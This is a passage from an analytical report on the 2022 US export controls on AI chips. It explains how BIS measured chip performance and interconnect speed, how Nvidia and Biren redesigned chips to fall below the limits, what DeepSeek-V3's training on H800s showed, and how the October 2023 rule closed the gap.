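A fixed limit becomes outdated as chips improve, even if the measure is accurate. The score of Nvidia's leading chip rose almost eightfold in the five years from the V100 to the H100. In *SIA Comments on Interim Final Rule* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents most of the US chip industry, warned that laptops, phones and even cars might eventually exceed the 2022 thresholds. It asked whether BIS intended to keep the limits static, and noted that governments had eventually stopped restricting other products, such as consumer encryption, because they could no longer control them.

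In reply to similar comments, BIS said it would keep reviewing the controls, including technical limits that might need to change over time, but it did not promise to raise them. The repeated increases in the computer-speed limit during the 1990s support the association's warning, but they came under a policy of staying a certain distance ahead. A government that wants the largest possible lead has less reason to raise a limit just because chips have become faster.

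Consumer products were much closer to the lower limits for Iran, Syria and North Korea (8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second), which BIS put in paragraph 3A991.p. The performance figure in that paragraph has no bit-length factor, so 8 trillion operations per second count the same on 4-bit numbers as on 64-bit numbers. For a chip that works with 8-bit numbers, the limit is one seventy-fifth of the 3A090 limit. The V100's performance at 16 bits is almost 16 times the 3A991.p limit.

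Paragraph 4A994.l covers computers that contain chips described in 3A991.p. In 2023 BIS applied the new way of counting multiply-accumulate steps to 3A991.p but kept the limit at 8 TOPS and again omitted bit length. BIS also made products under both paragraphs eligible for an existing licence exception for consumer communication devices.

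## How the rule measured links between chips and whole supercomputers

Under entry 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. BIS called this speed the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate. A separate control on whole supercomputers depended on the machine's combined speed and on what the exporter knew about the buyer.

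### What counted towards the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied 3A090 to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the 600-gigabyte-per-second rate to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories. "Aggregate" means the exporter adds up all the chip's inputs and outputs. "Bidirectional" means both outgoing and incoming data count, so a link that carries 25 gigabytes per second each way adds 50 to the total.

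Nvidia's A100 has twelve links of that speed, under the brand name NVLink, which add up to 600. It also has a PCI Express (PCIe) connection, the standard slot through which a computer's main processor sends it work. The main processor is an integrated circuit and not a memory chip, so this traffic counts as well, at about 32 gigabytes per second each way:

12 × 50 + 2 × 32 = 664 gigabytes per second

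The A100 was about 11 per cent above the limit, although its advertised NVLink rate only equalled the limit. Disabling one NVLink would still have left the chip over the limit at 614 GB/s, but disabling two would have lowered it to 564 GB/s, and it would have needed no licence under 3A090.

BIS did not explain why it left out volatile memory. It probably did so because almost every fast graphics chip exchanges data with its own memory at more than 600 gigabytes per second, whether or not the chip is suitable for a cluster. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for gaming computers, reaches 1,008 gigabytes per second. If BIS had counted memory, the transfer condition would have excluded very few powerful chips from the controls.

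The words "programmable to have" covered chips whose links a buyer could speed up after the sale. If a manufacturer slowed the links with a software setting that the buyer could reverse, the exporter had to use the higher rate. The same applied to chips whose buyers configure the circuits, including connections to other chips.

*Where the Chips Fall*, a later paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that BIS put too much weight on link speed, because manufacturers could understate the rate or sell chips with "configurable" speeds. The rule's wording already covered configurable chips, so the problem there was mainly enforcement. Understated rates were harder to deal with because BIS relied on the manufacturer's published figure for this rate too. A chip that reached 600 despite a lower published figure would still have fit the description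 in 3A090, but officials would have had to test it to find out.

### What chips exchange during training

Developers divide training among chips in three main ways, and large training runs usually combine them.

In data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the model and works on its own portion of the training text. The chips must exchange one number for every parameter, but only once per step, and they can start sending the first results while still calculating the rest.

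Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications among chips. Each chip stores a slice of the matrix and calculates part of the answer, and the chips then combine their parts. They do this several times in every layer of the model (GPT-3 has 96 layers), and they usually can't begin the next calculation until this exchange is finished. Developers therefore tend to use tensor parallelism only among the chips in one server, where the links are fastest.

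In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips handles a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. This usually requires the least communication. Its main drawback is idle time, because the chips with the last layers must wait for the first results to arrive.

The 600-gigabyte-per-second limit mostly measured links within a server. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip A100 server, each chip could send 300 gigabytes per second to the other seven, but only about 25 to the network that connected the servers. A high transfer rate was therefore a good sign that a chip was designed for data centres, but a much weaker indicator of how quickly data would move through a cluster of several thousand chips.

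### An exchange among eight chips

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on an operation called all-reduce, in which every chip starts with its own list of numbers and finishes with the sum of all the lists. Suppose that eight chips each have a list of 1 gigabyte, which is enough for 500 million 16-bit numbers. A common method arranges them in a ring:

1. Each chip divides its list into eight pieces of 0.125 gigabytes.
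2. Each chip sends one piece to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it and passes on the result. After seven rounds, every chip has the complete sum for one piece.
3. The chips pass the completed pieces around the ring for seven more rounds, until all of them have the whole sum.

Each chip sends 14 pieces, or 1.75 gigabytes, and receives the same amount. In general, when summing D gigabytes across a ring of N chips, each chip sends 2 × D × (N − 1)/N gigabytes, which approaches 2D as N grows.

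Chips send and receive at the same time, so the time an exchange takes depends on the speed in one direction. An A100 with 300 gigabytes per second each way needs at least 1.75/300 seconds, or 5.8 milliseconds. At 200 gigabytes per second each way, or 400 in total for these links, the exchange takes 8.75 milliseconds.

The slower chip takes 50 per cent longer to exchange data, but the effect on the whole training run depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges. If they calculate for 100 milliseconds before each exchange and pause during it, the slower links add less than 3 per cent to the total time. If they calculate for only 10 milliseconds, the slower links add about 18 per cent. Cutting the transfer rate by a third therefore slows training most when chips do little work between exchanges, as they may when many of them share each matrix.

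### Why a chip had to reach both limits

The table applies the two limits to four Nvidia products. Transfer rates are in gigabytes per second, and the A100 is the 80-gigabyte version.

| Chip | Bits × TOPS | NVLink | PCIe | Total that counted | Memory (not counted) | Met both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 300 | 32 | 332 | 900 | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | 2,039 | Yes |
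| H100 | about 15,824 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | 3,350 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | none | 64 | 64 | 1,008 | No |

The RTX 4090 went on sale five days after BIS released the rule. It had a higher performance score than the A100 but no NVLink. A limit on performance alone would have required a licence for a card people bought for gaming.

CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published that October, explained the test as an attempt by the White House to confine the controls to chips designed for networking in the data centres and supercomputing sites that train and run large models. Chinese buyers would still be able to get powerful chips meant for individual computers, such as those in game consoles. This fits Kendler's official account, which described the restricted chips as "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips".

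Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) saw the appeal of a simpler test. In CNAS's *America’s commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, he said the government might look only at computing power and stop searching for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". According to the article, this would extend the restrictions to less powerful chips and could affect graphics processors for video games, a $40 billion market. Some gaming products, such as the RTX 4090, would have been caught even without a lower performance limit.

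The two-part test spared these products but left a major gap, because it set no limit on the performance of chips with slower links. A chip ten times as fast as the A100 would have needed no licence under 3A090 if its transfer rate was 599. BIS also set no limit on how many such chips a customer could buy. *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the rule on this point too, arguing that BIS underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, even very inefficiently.

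The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have decided which chips to control by the product they were for, as it did for network equipment. The chips in network switches can move thousands of gigabytes per second, so they easily met the transfer condition, but BIS kept them outside the controls because it did not classify switches and routers as computers.

### Dies, packages and disabled links

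Exporters could add up an A100's links fairly easily because Nvidia makes it from a single processor die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Other manufacturers put several dies into one package and connect them with very fast internal links. BIS did not specify whether the limit applied to the die or to the finished package.

The way the rule measured links mattered for the BR100, a chip from the Chinese company Biren. *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the BR100 contains two dies and the BR104 contains one die of the same design. Each die has up to 256 gigabytes per second of bandwidth over BLink, Biren's counterpart to NVLink, and 128 over CXL, which connects it to the main processor. Each die also has an 896-gigabyte-per-second link to a neighbouring die, but this link is inactive in the BR104.

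| What the exporter counts | BR104 | BR100 |
|---|---|---|
| BLink only | 256 | 512 |
| BLink and CXL | 384 | 640 |
| All links on a single die, active or not | 1,280 | 1,280 |

The text of 3A090 covered all inputs and outputs, which ruled out the first method but allowed either of the other two. The link between dies counts if each die is an integrated circuit, because it then carries data from one circuit to another, but not if the whole package is the integrated circuit, because the link is then internal. The entry referred exporters to an older list of examples that includes both single-die and multichip circuits, so it didn't settle which definition applied.

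Entry 4A090 covered any computer or circuit board that contained a restricted chip, so a board with a single A100 was controlled. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products with only one restricted chip, but BIS refused because manufacturers could have used such products to get around the control. The limits applied to each chip separately, and the rule did not require adding up the figures for all the chips on a board. A board with eight chips that had transfer rates of 500 gigabytes per second each therefore stayed outside both 3A090 and 4A090.

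Manufacturers often switch off part of a chip, sometimes permanently, because it is faulty or to create a cheaper model. A permanently disabled link is presumably not "programmable", but the rule didn't mention such links or explain how a manufacturer could prove that nobody could restore them. SemiAnalysis argued that the government couldn't check this and should therefore restrict the BR104 too. It also thought Chinese packaging firms might take BR104s apart and use the dies to build BR100s. The article gives no example of anyone doing this, so the claim is better read as a warning about what was technically possible. Biren responded to the rule by disabling one of the BR100's eight BLinks, which reduced its total transfer rate to 576 GB/s.

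The 2022 rule included a note on wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut individual dies, although SemiAnalysis also complained that BIS had given no guidance on them. Under the note, exporters had to judge a wafer by the limits for chips once its function had been determined, so a company could not avoid the control by shipping uncut wafers. The note didn't cover how to count a link that would work only after another company had packaged two dies together.

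It was also unclear how to add up the speeds. Manufacturers usually advertise NVLink-type connections with both directions added together, but they often give network speeds for one direction only, and in bits rather than bytes (a byte is eight bits). A brochure may list each connection separately without giving a total. Some connections can also serve more than one purpose. CXL, for example, can link a chip to a processor, in which case the traffic counts toward the total, or to extra volatile memory, in which case it doesn't. The rule's reference to programmable chips suggests that exporters should have counted such a connection in full.

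One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate or add a note explaining how to calculate it (Topic 21). BIS replied in its 2023 rule that it "retains this parameter" in the new version of 3A090 and had rewritten the technical notes for clarity, but the new version has no condition on transfer rate. The measure stayed, without a definition, in 3A991.p, the entry with the lower limits for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

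### The limit for a whole supercomputer

BIS did add up the performance of chips in its separate control on supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. BIS explained that the space corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks 6.5 feet tall, enough for 400 racks of the size in its example. The measured space could include empty floor between racks and extend over adjacent storeys.

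An A100 performs up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so 5,129 of them reach 100 petaflops. An H100 performs 67 trillion, so 1,493 are enough. One generation of chips reduced the number needed by more than two-thirds. This supports the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint about fixed limits, which included the supercomputer definition.

Kendler described the machines above the limit as "exascale supercomputers". Exascale normally means a thousand petaflops, ten times the figure in the definition. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which became the world's fastest computer in 2016, already peaked at about 125 petaflops. Existing Chinese machines could therefore exceed the limit if they were compact enough.

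The speed of the links inside the machine did not affect the total. In a note, BIS described a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" processing cores, and a commenter asked whether the type of connection mattered. BIS replied that the note added no requirement. It had in mind cores working in parallel at one location over a fast connection "such as Infiniband or Ethernet", not computers linked over long distances by the internet. Under the 2006 formula for computer speed, BIS had rated a cluster of ordinary servers on Ethernet by its fastest server alone, but by 2022 such a cluster could count as a supercomputer.

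The supercomputer control partly covered gaps in 3A090, the control on individual chips. A Chinese buyer who assembled 5,200 chips with the A100's arithmetic speed but slower links could stay outside the chip limits and still exceed the supercomputer limit. But the supercomputer definition counted only 64-bit and 32-bit performance, while most AI training used 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of specialised AI chips with low 64-bit and 32-bit performance could therefore train large models and remain below 100 petaflops. An operator could probably also avoid the definition by spreading the racks over a larger area, though this would require longer cables.

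### What the exporter had to know

An exporter needed a licence when it had "knowledge", at the time of export, that an item would go into a supercomputer in China or help someone design, build, run or repair one. Crossing the limit did not by itself make a sale illegal. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately ignores the facts. Where the control applied, BIS presumed it would deny licences for most buyers and allowed no licence exceptions, even for spare parts.

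The control covered a wide range of products. One commenter complained that it might stop the shipment of an ordinary laptop if someone was going to use it in a supercomputer (Topic 58). BIS rejected the claim that it had not identified its concerns, and pointed to the technical limits in the definition. It was less clear about free-standing data storage, writing in consecutive sentences that such equipment is not a component of a computer and that it counts as a "component" under the control.

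A seller could look up a chip's transfer rate on a data sheet, but to apply the supercomputer limit it had to know how many chips a customer owned and how much space they occupied. Kendler advised exporters to ask BIS for guidance when a customer was publicly known to be working at the petaflops level but its floor space was unknown. BIS expected this control to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chip controls.

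A commenter in Topic 47 noted that a Chinese operator might buy equipment for a site below the limit and then "quietly" upgrade the site with parts from other suppliers. A signed statement about the intended use would then be out of date, and sellers might feel obliged to collect new statements from every computer site in China for every transaction. The commenter asked for a published list of known supercomputers.

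BIS answered that it would keep adding organisations involved with supercomputers to the Entity List. It encouraged exporters to obtain statements from customers but did not expect one from every computer user in China. Exporters had to assess the information they received in the normal course of business. A seller who had no reason to suspect an upgrade had therefore broken no rule, and the chips were already in China. The operator's main penalty came later, because anyone subject to US export law who knew about the upgrade would need a licence to supply parts or repairs.

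A Chinese company could also avoid the limit by renting time on a supercomputer in another country, because the control covered only machines in China or on their way there. When this possibility came up under Topic 46, BIS said it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate such services. It asked for further comments in the 2023 rule.

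## Chips redesigned to fall below the limits, and how well they trained models

Because 3A090 covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia and Biren lowered their chips' transfer rates and kept arithmetic speeds above the performance limit. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later trained a leading model on Nvidia's redesigned chips and explained how it coped with the slower links. Its account is the most detailed evidence of how those links hindered a developer, although DeepSeek did not run the same training on unrestricted chips.

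### Cutting links or cutting arithmetic

To get the H100 below the performance limit, Nvidia would have had to cut its arithmetic speed by about 70 per cent. To get it below the interconnect limit, Nvidia had to cut only a third of the chip's 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, or about 42 per cent of the total bandwidth if the PCIe connection is included.

A simple model shows how each kind of cut affects training. Suppose chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data, and exchanges take up a share s of each training step. A redesigned chip keeps a fraction a of its arithmetic speed and a fraction b of its link speed. If the original step took one unit of time, the new one takes:

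(1 − s)/a + s/b

If chips spend 15 per cent of each training step exchanging data, slowing the links between them by a third makes the step 7.5 per cent longer. Slowing the arithmetic by a third makes it 42.5 per cent longer, because arithmetic takes up the other 85 per cent. The table applies the same 15 per cent share to the choices Nvidia faced.

| Change to the chip | Effect on the training step |
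|---|---|
| A100, arithmetic cut by 4% | 3.4% longer |
| A100, NVLink cut from 600 to 500 | 3.0% longer |
| A100, NVLink cut from 600 to 400 | 7.5% longer |
| H100, arithmetic cut by 70% | 195% longer |
| H100, NVLink cut from 900 to 400 | 19% longer |

Cutting the links was clearly the better choice for the H100, because exchanges between chips would have to take up about 65 per cent of a training step before it did more harm than cutting arithmetic. For the A100, the smallest sufficient cut to either would do about as much harm. One possible reason to cut the A100's links anyway is that only customers who use several chips together would notice, whereas slower arithmetic would be noticeable to everyone.

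The model probably overstates the harm from slower links. It assumes that all data travels over NVLink, but in a large cluster much of it travels over the network between servers, which Nvidia's redesign did not slow. It also assumes that chips never calculate while they exchange data.

### Nvidia's A800 and H800

Nvidia had a replacement for the A100, the A800, ready before the end of 2022. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the A800 had an NVLink rate of 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600, while its other main specifications stayed the same or nearly so. The rule covered chips "programmable to have" a higher rate, and a spokesperson said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had left room for a 500-gigabyte version. Such a chip would have reached 564 gigabytes per second with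 PCIe included, which was still below the limit.

Nvidia could move so quickly because it did not have to design a new chip. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that Nvidia builds spare circuits and electrical fuses into its chips. If part of a chip is defective, the company can blow a fuse to switch that part off and still sell the chip. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by using these fuses to slow their links. The H800 took some minor re-engineering.

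This surprised the officials who had designed the rule. CSIS's government sources said the officials had considered that Nvidia might develop a chip for China that exceeded only one of the two limits, but had assumed this would take the usual several years. They expected Chinese customers to rely on the V100 from 2017 until then. The A800 had two and a half times the V100's 16-bit speed. Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 the government knew internally that the policy would not have its intended effect.

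A blown fuse is also harder to undo than a restriction in software. Nvidia's driver software for its RTX 4090 gaming card blocked direct communication between cards. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that a startup called Tiny Corp. released modified drivers in 2024 that removed the block. The cards could then exchange data without going through the main processor's memory, but they still lacked NVLink connections.

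Early reports gave the wrong link speed for the H800. Tom's Hardware reported 300 gigabytes per second, based on a Reuters source who had said the rate was about half the H100's. Half of the H100's 900 is 450, so the website had probably halved the A100's 600 instead. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek engineers who used the chip, later gave the NVLink rate as 400 gigabytes per second. Lenovo Press, which published specifications for the H800 cards that Lenovo sold in China, also lists 400 for NVLink, plus 128 for PCIe. The correct NVLink figure is therefore 400, and the rule counted both links, for a total of 528. An H800 with 500 on NVLink would have reached 628 and needed a licence.

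The other difference from the H100 that Lenovo lists is that the H800 card performs 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the fastest H100. Zhao and colleagues attribute this cut to regulatory compliance too, although it made no difference under 3A090, which used only a chip's highest score. Nvidia was probably responding to the older limit on computer speed and the supercomputer control, both of which counted 64-bit arithmetic. It would take 125,000 H800 cards to reach the 64-bit supercomputer limit, compared with about 1,500 H100s. About 3,900 H800 cards would reach the 32-bit limit.

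The H800 remained fast at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training. The card version scored about 12,100 by Lenovo's figures, two and a half times the performance limit, and the version for large servers was faster still. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using H800s, according to Tom's Hardware.

Precise sales figures for the two chips are not public. CSIS reports that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year from 31 October 2022, but that total includes chips that few people used for AI. It is still far more than the $400 million in sales that Nvidia, on receiving its letter, warned it might lose.

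### Biren, Alibaba and Intel

Biren had even more reason to reduce interconnect speed. Its BR100 was rated at 2,048 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 16,384. Biren would have had to cut that speed by 71 per cent to fall below the performance limit. Instead it disabled one of the chip's eight BLinks, which lowered the total transfer rate by only 10 per cent.

The next table compares the three redesigns. The H800 figures are for the version for large servers, and the transfer rates include PCIe or the equivalent connection on Biren's chip.

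| Redesigned chip | Bits × TOPS | Share of performance limit | Transfer rate before and after (GB/s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 104% | 664 to 464 | 30% |
| H800 | about 15,824 | 330% | 1,028 to 528 | 49% |
| BR100 | 16,384 | 341% | 640 to 576 | 10% |

Biren also depended on TSMC, which made its chips and had to comply with the US rule itself. Reports from the weeks after the rule conflict about what TSMC decided. *Chinese chip startup shows key gap in Biden export curbs*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Air Freight News, reported that Biren and TSMC had reviewed the designs and concluded that the rule did not cover them. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein agreed that Biren's chip was "just below the threshold". TechNode, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that TSMC had suspended its work with Biren because it was unsure whether the chips complied.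 Both accounts could be true if TSMC first accepted Biren's figures and later doubted them.

The doubts were reasonable, because the transfer rate depended on the counting method. A senior Biren engineer told the Financial Times that there were "several ways" to calculate it. SemiAnalysis argued that the count should include the fast link between the BR100's two dies, which would put the chip over the limit with or without the eighth BLink. It also noted that Biren's performance figures assumed a clock speed of one billion cycles per second, which the company could easily change.

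The vague wording hurt Biren more than Nvidia. Nvidia had a finished chip with links that were easy to count, and its 800-series chips were well below the transfer limit. Biren's chip was only 24 gigabytes per second below the limit, and under one plausible reading of the wording it was over. The chip's manufacturer risked breaking US law if that reading was correct.

Bloomberg still expected the controls to cap Biren's progress, since improvements to its chips were likely to exceed the limits. That holds for improvements in transfer rate, but Biren could have kept increasing arithmetic speed without a licence under 3A090 as long as the transfer rate stayed below 600 GB/s.

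The Financial Times reported that Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was studying how to redesign a new AI chip, which could take months and cost more than $10 million. T-Head said that its main products were only for Alibaba's own use and complied with the regulations. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) reports that Intel released a reduced version of its Gaudi 2 AI chip for China.

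Gupta and Reddie also warned about very large chips, which keep most of their data traffic on one piece of silicon and so rely less on links to other chips. Their example was the WSE-2, a chip from the American company Cerebras that takes up an entire wafer. They wrote that it fell below the 2022 limits, but SemiAnalysis listed Cerebras's chip among those the rule covered. Gupta and Reddie's classification is doubtful because they describe the rule's two conditions as alternatives, when a chip had to meet both to be covered. Their broader point is sound, since a limit on links between chips has less effect on training if more of the work fits on one chip.

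### Compliance or evasion

Nvidia described its 800-series chips as "fully compliant with export control regulations", and CSIS agrees that the company sold them without violating the controls. BIS had published exact figures so that companies could tell which products needed a licence, and had kept the controls narrow to limit harm to trade. Published limits normally allow companies to design products that fall below them, and a company cannot comply with a stricter limit that officials have in mind but have not published.

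Those who call the redesigns evasion judge them by the rule's purpose. The government wanted to keep the largest possible lead in AI, and its officials had expected Chinese buyers to be limited to the V100. SemiAnalysis accused Biren of trying to evade sanctions. Before the rule, a Biren employee had told SemiAnalysis that the BR100 would use all eight BLinks, so Biren dropped the eighth only once it had a legal reason. HotHardware wrote that Nvidia had "sidestepped" the controls, without using the word "evaded".

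Nvidia has a stronger case than Biren that it complied, because nobody disputed its chips' published figures or how to count them. Biren's case depended on not counting the link between dies. But the timing of Biren's change does not show that it broke the rule, since any company adjusting a product to a new law does so after learning of it.

If the redesigns were lawful, the government's remedy was to change the limits, which it did in October 2023. A senior official told reporters that month that the new rules were "really focused" on closing loopholes, Export Compliance Daily reported. BIS could have acted sooner by sending another is-informed letter, as it had for the A100 in 2022, but the A800 and H800 stayed on sale for most of the following year.

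### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. In a summary of its new rule, BIS said it had dropped the transfer-rate condition because of public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The conclusion about training was a judgement by officials, and the best public evidence for it came out more than a year later.

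In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model it had trained on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training run at 2.788 million chip-hours. The main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), used 2.664 million of those hours and took less than two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the full run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

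DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. Zhao and colleagues put the computation at about 250 billion operations per token, which comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations for the main stage of training, about twelve times GPT-3's total. The H800 was good enough to train a model at the level of the best models of mid-2024.

The model's design made communication between chips especially important. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Much of the model consists of "experts", groups of parameters that each process only some of the tokens. A typical layer has 256 experts, spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Eight of them process each token, so the chips must send the token's data to wherever those experts are and then collect the results. Before any optimisation, this exchange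 took about as long as the calculations.

DeepSeek's main solution was to calculate and transfer data at the same time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches of text into the model's layers from both ends and pairs the calculation for one batch with the data transfer for another. A step then takes roughly as long as the slower of the two activities, instead of as long as both combined. If calculation remains the slower one, somewhat slower links don't increase the training time.

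The company also reduced the amount of data that had to travel between servers:

1. The model may choose experts on at most four of the eight servers for any one token.
2. A chip sends the token's data once to each of those servers over the network, even if several of the chosen experts are there.
3. Inside each server, the receiving chip passes the data on over NVLink to the chips that hold the experts.

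DeepSeek sent data out as 8-bit numbers, which halved the volume compared with 16-bit numbers. It mostly used 16-bit numbers for the results coming back, where accuracy mattered more.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism (splitting individual matrix calculations among chips) during training because Zhao and colleagues found it inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. Without it, each chip had to hold a larger part of the model in memory, so engineers saved space by, for example, storing some values with fewer bits and recalculating others when needed.

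During training, these methods assigned up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, about 15 per cent, to communication, so those blocks could not do the model's arithmetic. The cluster achieved 39 or 44 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts part of the work. Those percentages overstate how fully the cluster was used, because DeepSeek did most of its multiplication on 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak speed is twice as high.

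### How much of the difficulty came from the export limits

Much of this engineering worked around a bottleneck that the 2022 rule had not created. Each H800 could send 200 gigabytes per second over NVLink to other chips in its server, but only 50 over the network to other servers. Standard H100 servers use network adapters of the same speed. DeepSeek reduced traffic on this slower network by sending each token to at most four servers, and a developer with H100s would have had good reason to do the same.

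Nvidia's cut to NVLink may not have slowed the exchange of data between experts. DeepSeek measured about 160 gigabytes per second over NVLink in practice, 3.2 times the network's speed. It calculated that it could send each token to as many as 13 experts without extra communication time, and its model used eight, so the slower NVLink still had spare capacity. The clearest drawback of the cut was that it made tensor parallelism less attractive, but DeepSeek found a way to do without it.

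The effect could be larger when a model generates text. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model like DeepSeek-V3 could write a response if communication between chips were the only limit. The maximum was 67 tokens per second with chips linked at 50 gigabytes per second, and about 1,200 with Nvidia's later GB200 system, in which 72 chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. These figures show that link speed can matter greatly when a model writes text, but they don't measure the difference between an H800 and an H100, because they are theoretical and compare a network with a newer system. Training reasoning models also increasingly depends on generating text, because developers have the model write huge numbers of answers and reward the good ones.

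There is some doubt about whether DeepSeek used only H800s. CSIS notes that admitting to using H100s would have meant confessing to a breach of US law. The industry analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's methods were ideal for chips with slow links. This is good evidence that DeepSeek designed its system for H800s, though the methods that reduce traffic between servers would also make sense on H100s. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and tens of thousands of other Nvidia chips. CSIS concluded that H800s alone could have produced a model as good as V3.

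### Studies of other chips

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues examine the H20, a chip made for the later 2023 rule. They studied the code that the Chinese company Tencent released with its language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. Tencent said in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, and the code was consistent with that. It used Nvidia's communication software, a number format that Nvidia chips had supported only since the A100's generation, and a form of direct data transfer that Nvidia reserved for data-centre chips. These features ruled out many other chips but could not identify the H20 by themselves.

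The researchers argued that better software had reduced the advantage the United States hoped to get from hardware controls. Tencent had used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic and software that divides a model's data among many chips. But the researchers did not train the model on other chips or measure how much longer the H20s took. American companies can also use these techniques on faster hardware. The study therefore shows that a Chinese company could train a strong model on chips below a limit, but not how much the chips slowed the company down.

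Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best chip designs that the rules would allow. Compared with a restricted baseline chip, their best designs were 4 per cent faster at processing a prompt and 27 per cent faster at writing the response. They looked only at running finished models, and the limits they considered included some later than those of 2022. Still, the result shows that designers can improve features that the rules do not limit, as well as disable parts of an existing chip.

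### Whether the limits still raised costs

Defenders of the controls can argue that the limits made training more expensive even though Chinese companies trained good models on these chips, and some of DeepSeek's experience supports them. Its engineers wrote special low-level code to manage communication between chips and gave up part of each chip's arithmetic capacity for it. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues called "policy and regulatory constraints". They did not say which policies they meant, but since the H800 was legal to buy until late 2023, the constraints may have come from the rules that followed.

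The slower links probably cost DeepSeek much less than the chips themselves did. In the simple model used earlier, the H800's slower NVLink makes each training step 19 per cent longer. If DeepSeek-V3 had suffered that full delay, it would account for about 440,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or $0.9 million at the assumed price. The true figure was probably lower, because DeepSeek ran most of its communication at the same time as calculation and sent much of the data over a network that Nvidia had not slowed. For comparison, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

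Working around the slow links also took extra engineering, which favoured companies with unusual skills. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose business depended on fast computing, and CSIS says this background gave it experience in getting the most out of data centres. A company without such engineers might have lost more time to slow links. But DeepSeek has since published much of its communication software, so other developers can use the same methods without inventing them.

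Buyers' behaviour also suggests that the performance loss was modest. According to CSIS, The Information reported effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling of restricted chips while the A800 and H800 were on sale. Chinese dealers did sell restricted chips on a smaller scale, according to a June 2023 Reuters investigation cited by Gupta and colleagues. Smuggled chips cost more and carried legal risks, so the lack of large-scale demand shows only that most buyers did not think the faster links were worth the extra money and legal risk.

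Training the same model on equal numbers of H100s and H800s would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. A fair test would let engineers adapt the software to each chip, because code written for fast links would understate what the H800 can do. It would also have to cover several cluster sizes and types of model, since the amount of communication varies with both. DeepSeek's figures give the total cost of one carefully optimised run, but they don't separate the effect of slower links from that of its model design, its use of 8-bit arithmetic or the skill of its engineers.

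## How the October 2023 rule closed the gap

On 17 October 2023 BIS released a rule under which slow links no longer exempted a chip from the controls. The new test combines the old performance score with performance density, a measure of the chip's arithmetic speed relative to its silicon area. It also considers whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The rule also extended the controls to more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

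### Why BIS dropped the link-speed condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from press and other public reports, comments on the 2022 rule and information from intelligence agencies that chips such as the A800 were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters the day before the release that the updates were "specifically designed to control access to computing power". A customer can buy the same amount of computing power even if the links between chips are slow. A training run can use less of it, but engineers can recover much of the loss.

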